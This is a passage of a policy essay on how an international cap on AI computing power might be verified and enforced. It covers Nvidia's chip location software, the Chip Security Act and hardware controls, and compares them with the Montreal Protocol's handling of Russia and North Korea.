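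Nvidia has built software to verify where its chips are. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software times messages to Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other ways of locating a computer over the internet. It was to start with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have more security features than earlier ones. Nvidia stressed that installation was optional and that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers would not opt in.

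IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips. It will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) links the timing to a Senate hearing that week, at which Jensen Huang was due to testify. IANS still named Huang as chief executive, despite the report in November that he had resigned.

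Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, adds that Nvidia will send inspectors to customers' sites. Udinmwen calls the tracking "hardware-level", but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes software that uses signal delay and data from the servers. The tracking covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported and about half a per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count.

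Even so, the requirement is an improvement. It would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder, since a dummy server can't sign anything and the real servers would have responded from too far away or not at all. But the software runs on machines that the customer controls, and a smuggled chip that nobody connects to the internet sends no report. Nvidia and the Bureau would have to treat a missing report as a warning and send an inspector. Most chips that don't report will be broken or switched off, so inspectors could easily be busy with false alarms.

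### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make verification a legal duty, and said the technology already existed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the reporters asked. Its announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

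The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose signals from the chip, statements by the company or periodic audits, and the mechanism would have to work only "to the maximum extent practicable". If Commerce settled for company statements, the law would add little, because much of the alleged smuggling relied on false statements about destinations.

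Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December. Newsroom America describes it as one of three chip bills that negotiators might add to the annual defence act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the act. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, but the text was not yet public.

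The argument over feasibility is partly about whom the check must defeat. Even imperfect software may deter a smuggler in Malaysia who wants to resell servers quickly. Scher and Thiergart have in mind a government with a large budget and years to work on a few chips. Nvidia's claim that it could meet the bill's requirements is therefore compatible with their view that the same check would not yet be safe to rely on in a treaty.

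### Limits and reports inside the chip

The tools described so far show where a chip is. Enforcing a cap on use also requires checking what the chip does, and several researchers want to build that check into the hardware.

One design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, which inspectors would compare with the work the owner had declared, or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. A casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could take less than two years to design and test and could then be added to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in 2026, still judged such tools inadequate.

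Limits on data exchange are closer to being ready. Chips training a large model must constantly send one another large amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers users' questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still serve customers but would be almost useless in a big training run. They think manufacturers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to enter the building to check that nobody had added a faster cable, but they would not need to read any code.

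A more general approach is to account for a data centre's time. The owner keeps a log of every job, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs elsewhere to check that the log is accurate. The owner must then show that too little time is left over for a forbidden run. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 10,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. To prove that it had not used 10^24 FLOP of that on a secret model, the owner would have to account for 96 per cent of the month's computing. A patient developer could spread the run over a year, which would raise the figure to 99.7 per cent. Both sides would also have to trust the place where inspectors rerun the jobs, since the jobs may contain trade secrets, and no such place exists yet.

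A chip could also be built to work only with a current licence, which an authority would renew every few months. Unlike with the other tools, owners who hid a chip would lose the use of it when the licence ran out. But the authority could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. Few governments would accept that from a rival, and attackers would have a strong reason to target the licensing system. Nvidia's insistence that its chips contain no kill switches suggests that its customers already worry about this.

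Researchers disagree about how much of this technology a treaty would need. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access can often stand in for the missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten think a full set of controls on declared sites is sufficient today, because if the instruments leave any doubt, inspectors can take the drastic step of having the power cut off and checking that it stays off. They think better technology would mainly let permitted work continue and make the controls cheaper, which would make governments more willing to sign.

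Older chips are harder to monitor because millions of them are already in use without the security features of the newest designs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether instruments outside the chip could monitor all of them. Fitting a secure processor to each one would mean letting foreign technicians handle every server in the country, or at least check the work afterwards. A government that agreed to this would presumably also let inspectors in to count the chips.

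## What happens when a country exceeds its cap

Once the figures or an inspector show that a country has exceeded its limit, other countries have to decide how to respond. Under the Montreal Protocol, a committee asks the government to explain and then helps it plan a return to compliance. The Parties have suspended a country's rights under the treaty only once, in November 2025.

### The Implementation Committee

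In 1987, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol postponed deciding what would happen to a country that exceeded its cap. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the United States proposed a detailed procedure near the end of the talks, which some Europeans saw as an attempt to clutter the agenda. The Parties agreed on an interim procedure in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992.

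A case usually begins with a country's annual report. If the reported total exceeds the limit, the Ozone Secretariat asks the government to explain and normally gives it three months. A government can also report itself or accuse another, though by the end of 1995 no government had accused another. Unresolved cases go to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten Parties from different regions that serve two-year terms and usually meet twice a year. The government can present its case but can't help draft the recommendation. If the country did exceed its limit, the Committee asks for a plan with a target for each year until the country is back within it. The annual Meeting of the Parties then decides, and in the years Victor studied it never departed far from the Committee's advice. The Committee may gather information inside a country only if invited, and an Ozone Secretariat official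 knew of no case where it had done so.

The Meeting can offer help with data, technology or money, or issue a caution. It can also suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade.

Most cases end well before that. By August 2025, nine developing countries had reported 2024 figures above their limits. Five came back within their limits through a higher baseline or corrected data. Zambia, for example, had double-counted some refrigerant blends by also counting their ingredients.

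Saint Vincent and the Grenadines did exceed its 2024 limit of 25,280 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, consuming 45,975 tonnes. It offered a plan to comply by 2035, which the Parties called unacceptable. The government had already cut imports so sharply in 2025 that repair firms struggled to meet demand, so it raised the quota again for 2026 and now promises to comply by 2027. The quantities are tiny, with 2024's consumption equal to about 32 tonnes of HFC-134a, and nobody has proposed a penalty.

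Victor concludes that the Committee gets results mainly when complying is fairly easy. In 1993 it asked nine countries to come and explain why they had not reported their baseline data. Six came, and five countries handed in data at the meeting or just before it. Mauritania did not report until 1995, within days of the Committee recommending that it lose its status as an Article 5 party, and with it the right to money from the Multilateral Fund.

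### Russia and its neighbours

Russia was a much harder case. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office estimates that in 1992 Russia made about 10 per cent of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals and used about 7 per cent. It was also the main supplier to the other former Soviet states. In May 1995, Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine jointly announced that they could not meet the treaty's January 1996 deadline for ending CFC use.

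The five countries asked the Meeting of the Parties for five more years. The Parties sent the request to the Committee, which treated it as five countries reporting themselves and considered each case separately. Poland and Bulgaria had a chance of meeting the deadline. The Committee told the other three to write plans, then sent the plans back for more detail and a clearer political commitment.

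The Committee had some leverage through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the GEF offered to pay, provided the Committee approved each country's plan. Russia had ignored repeated requests for even estimates of its past use, but it produced the full figures once the Committee refused to approve a plan without them.

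The Parties also limited Russia's exports over its objections (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*), although the official record lists the decision as adopted "by consensus". The decision's wording was ambiguous. Victor reads it as banning the re-export of Russian chemicals through other former Soviet states, but not explicitly banning direct sales to developing countries. Russian export controls were lax, and the decision may have mattered most because it gave other countries a justification for refusing Russian chemicals.

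In the end donors paid Russia to close its factories. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, ten countries pledged $19 million on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility (GEF). edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that the producers got the money only after inspectors confirmed that the plants were shut, and that the World Bank was to monitor them for another five years. The GEF put the cost at 20 cents per kilogram of capacity closed.

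Russia missed its CFC targets for 1999 and 2000, then reported a complete phase-out in 2001, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*. The phase-out took roughly the five extra years Russia had asked for. Meanwhile, Russian CFCs supplied much of Miami's black market. But the Parties got the factories closed without Russia leaving the treaty.

### North Korea

North Korea has an Article 5 party's limits on HCFCs, and it first broke them in 2019. The next year the Parties accepted its plan to comply by 2023. They agreed to treat it as a member in good standing as long as it kept to its targets, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. It met them in 2020 and 2022 and missed them in 2021 by the equivalent of about half a tonne of HCFC-22. After that the gap widened. These figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, in ODP tonnes, except for the last column,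 which is consumption minus production:

| Year | Production | Production allowed | Consumption | Consumption allowed | Implied net imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 | 33.22 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 | 32.99 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 | 29.82 |

The amounts allowed for 2021 and 2023 come from North Korea's plan, and the 2024 amounts are the treaty's ordinary limits. In effect, the plan for 2023 was to stop producing HCFCs and import about as much as before.

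North Korea says it could not do that without help. The Multilateral Fund had approved $22.9 million for the country by 2014, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15*. North Korea's envoy told the Committee in July 2025 that deliveries of equipment for making substitutes had stopped that year. UN agencies agree that Security Council sanctions make projects there essentially impossible. The Parties promised aid subject to those sanctions, so in practice they asked North Korea to convert its industry without the money that other developing countries get.

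In November 2025, after several warnings, the Parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and other members until North Korea complies. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) called the proposal a first under the Protocol. By then North Korea's consumption was only 1.4 per cent above the ordinary limit, but its production was 21 per cent above.

The suspension may have changed very little. No country had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021. Yet by its own figures, North Korea imported about 30 ODP tonnes more than it exported in 2024, which is some 540 tonnes if it was all HCFC-22. Either someone was shipping HCFCs there without declaring them or the figures are wrong. A ban won't stop undeclared exports unless customs officers in the exporting country look for them.

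In December 2025 North Korea called the suspension unacceptable but said it would keep trying to meet its obligations. By July 2026 it had not reported its figures for 2025, when its limit was due to halve. The Secretariat had trouble reaching North Korean officials, and the Committee discussed holding an online workshop and asking another country to mediate.

The main difference between the two cases is probably that money was available for Russia and not for North Korea. Russia also wanted to stay on good terms with the donors. Trade measures alone did not bring either country into compliance, though two cases can't prove much.

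### The fund and the trade ban

By 2012 the Multilateral Fund had approved more than $2.8 billion for over 6,800 projects, according to OzonAction (2012). The Parties gave it just under $1 billion for 2024 to 2026, the most ever, but $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new. The Parties' expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports, so the fund will have 41 to 56 per cent of that. American negotiators had argued that the previous sum was too high, according to EIA, and the fund did have a lot of money left over. But if it runs short, developing countries could make their own compliance depend on getting more, as Victor warned in 1996.

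Donors have obligations too, but the treaty is vaguer about them. In the 1990s most donors regarded their contributions as binding, while the United States regarded its own as voluntary, and the agreement was deliberately written to leave the question open. Victor writes that the United States became less supportive of a strong compliance procedure partly because the Committee might have found it in breach over its contributions. Nobody put the question on the Committee's agenda, and when Russia was more than $54 million behind on its contributions, the other countries quietly left that out of its case.

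A country outside the treaty could escape the ban on trade with non-members by proving it was keeping to the limits, and by 1993 the Committee had accepted 13 of 22 such claims. Victor credits the trade ban and the fund with bringing most developing countries in, but he also thinks they made the procedure weak. Many governments joined to protect their trade without knowing whether they could comply, so they did not want a committee with real powers. The Parties also can't press too hard, because a country that loses its funding has less reason to stay.

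The treaty's own rules are also hard to strengthen. Talks about better licensing and measures against illegal trade failed in November 2025 and again in November 2026. At the 2026 talks, according to the Ozone Secretariat, delegates could not agree even on voluntary tools.

### Why the phase-out succeeded despite evasion

Given all this, 99.5 per cent looks surprisingly good. It is probably a little too high, because it presumably relies on what governments report. Unreported CFC-11 production between 2013 and 2018 came to at least 25,000 tonnes a year, more than 3 per cent of everything the world made in 1992. But even 96 or 97 per cent for those years would be a success.

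Cheap substitutes explain much of the compliance with the ozone treaty, especially in rich countries. Most of those countries cut CFCs and halons faster than the treaty required, although nobody was paying them to and they were in no danger of being shut out of trade. Substitutes don't explain what happened in Russia, where companies could have used the same ones but kept making CFCs until donors paid them to stop.

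Having few producers also helped. A car owner in Miami could evade the rules only as long as a factory somewhere was making CFC-12. When the Russian and Chinese factories closed, smugglers had only old stocks and whatever small illegal plants could make. Such plants made a lot for the Chinese foam industry, but only of one chemical and for a few years.

The trade ban better explains why countries joined than why they complied. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs offers a partial test, since its ban on trade with outsiders does not start until 2033. According to allAfrica, 176 of the 198 Parties have already ratified it, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that nearly all of them met their first targets. The ban may influence governments years in advance, or they may be joining for the money. The early HFC limits are also loose, so meeting them is weaker evidence than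 it seems.

The substitutes, the fund and the trade ban all came at the same time, so I can't say what percentage of the result each one caused. The substitutes seem to have been essential, because without them the fund would have had nothing to pay companies to switch to, and governments would have had to choose between refrigerators and the ozone layer. I think the fund and the trade ban then determined how many poorer countries took part, and how soon.

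### What a compute cap would have

A compute cap would lack the substitutes, but it would have even fewer producers to watch.

Refusing to sell AI chips to countries outside a treaty would be a severe threat to most of them. But the United States already refuses to sell its best chips to China, the country whose membership matters most, so it can't use that threat there. It could instead offer to relax the controls if China joined. China would then have something to lose by breaking the rules, much as Mauritania did.

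A fund would be hard to design. The Multilateral Fund can calculate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody has a comparable price for not training a more capable model. The sums would also be much larger. At 2025 prices, the ozone treaty's whole budget for the next three years would buy about 22,000 H100s. Members might instead share the benefits, for example by giving countries that accept low limits cheap access to AI models running elsewhere. Those countries would then depend on the supplier and might reasonably worry about being cut off.

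### Who would judge a breach

On the MIRI draft treaty's two-member Executive Council, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The ozone rule that keeps the accused country out of the drafting would not help much, because the accuser would then judge alone. A larger committee would be fairer, but the United States and China might not let ten other governments rule on their most valuable technology, given how the United States reacted to the possibility of a ruling on its fund contributions.

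The judges would also have to rule quickly. Six years passed between North Korea's first breach and the suspension, which is longer than a typical AI chip lasts. A committee that meets twice a year could rule on a country that bought too many chips. But a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run in about a day, so someone would need the authority to act on suspicion.

Stopping chip sales to a country that exceeds its cap would work slowly. If a country has 500,000 chips and 100,000 of them wear out each year, it still has 300,000 two years after its last delivery. Cutting off rented computing power is faster, because a cloud company can end a customer's access the same day. Countries that rent most of their chips would therefore be much easier to punish than countries that own them.

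A country that makes its own chips would be even harder to penalize. North Korea's own factories supplied 42 per cent of its HCFCs in 2024, and a trade suspension can't cut off that supply. China makes AI chips too, and the more it makes, the less a suspension would reduce its supply. Its factories still need foreign machines, so a suspension could work for now, but it would also give China a good reason to end that dependence sooner.

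The ozone procedure has never dealt with a rich great power that openly refused to comply. Russia in 1995 was close to bankrupt and had reported itself. China did act over CFC-11, but private companies were making the gas and the government had little reason to protect them. In the case of a secret training run, the government itself might be the offender. No committee could force the United States or China to stop, and other countries' only real response would be to drop their own limits. That threat might deter cheating if each side was sure of detecting it early, but carrying it out even once would end the treaty.

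### Whether ozone was too easy

The ozone treaty may be a poor guide to enforcing a compute cap, because it had cheap substitutes and a modest total cost, and a cap would have neither. The treaty also made substitution easier over time. Manufacturers have developed and adopted less-warming alternatives to HFCs faster since the Kigali Amendment, and world HFC production peaked in 2023. A compute cap would instead encourage more efficient algorithms, which would weaken the cap by letting developers do more with the same computing power.

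The ozone treaty was an easier case than a cap on AI computing power, so its success is weak evidence that a cap would work, but its problems are a good guide to what would go wrong. Most governments wanted the treaty to work and could afford it, yet companies sold at a loss to win quotas, smugglers relabelled cylinders, customs services didn't compare their records, and a known breach took six years to punish. A cap that cost governments more would probably have at least as many of these problems.

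Governments put little effort into policing refrigerants partly because a few smuggled tonnes did little damage. They would presumably pay for proper records and surprise inspections if they believed that an illegal training run could kill everyone, so the ozone treaty may be too pessimistic a guide to how well they would monitor computing caps. It is better evidence about punishment. North Korea's excess was small and undisputed, and the Parties still had nothing to withhold that would make it comply.
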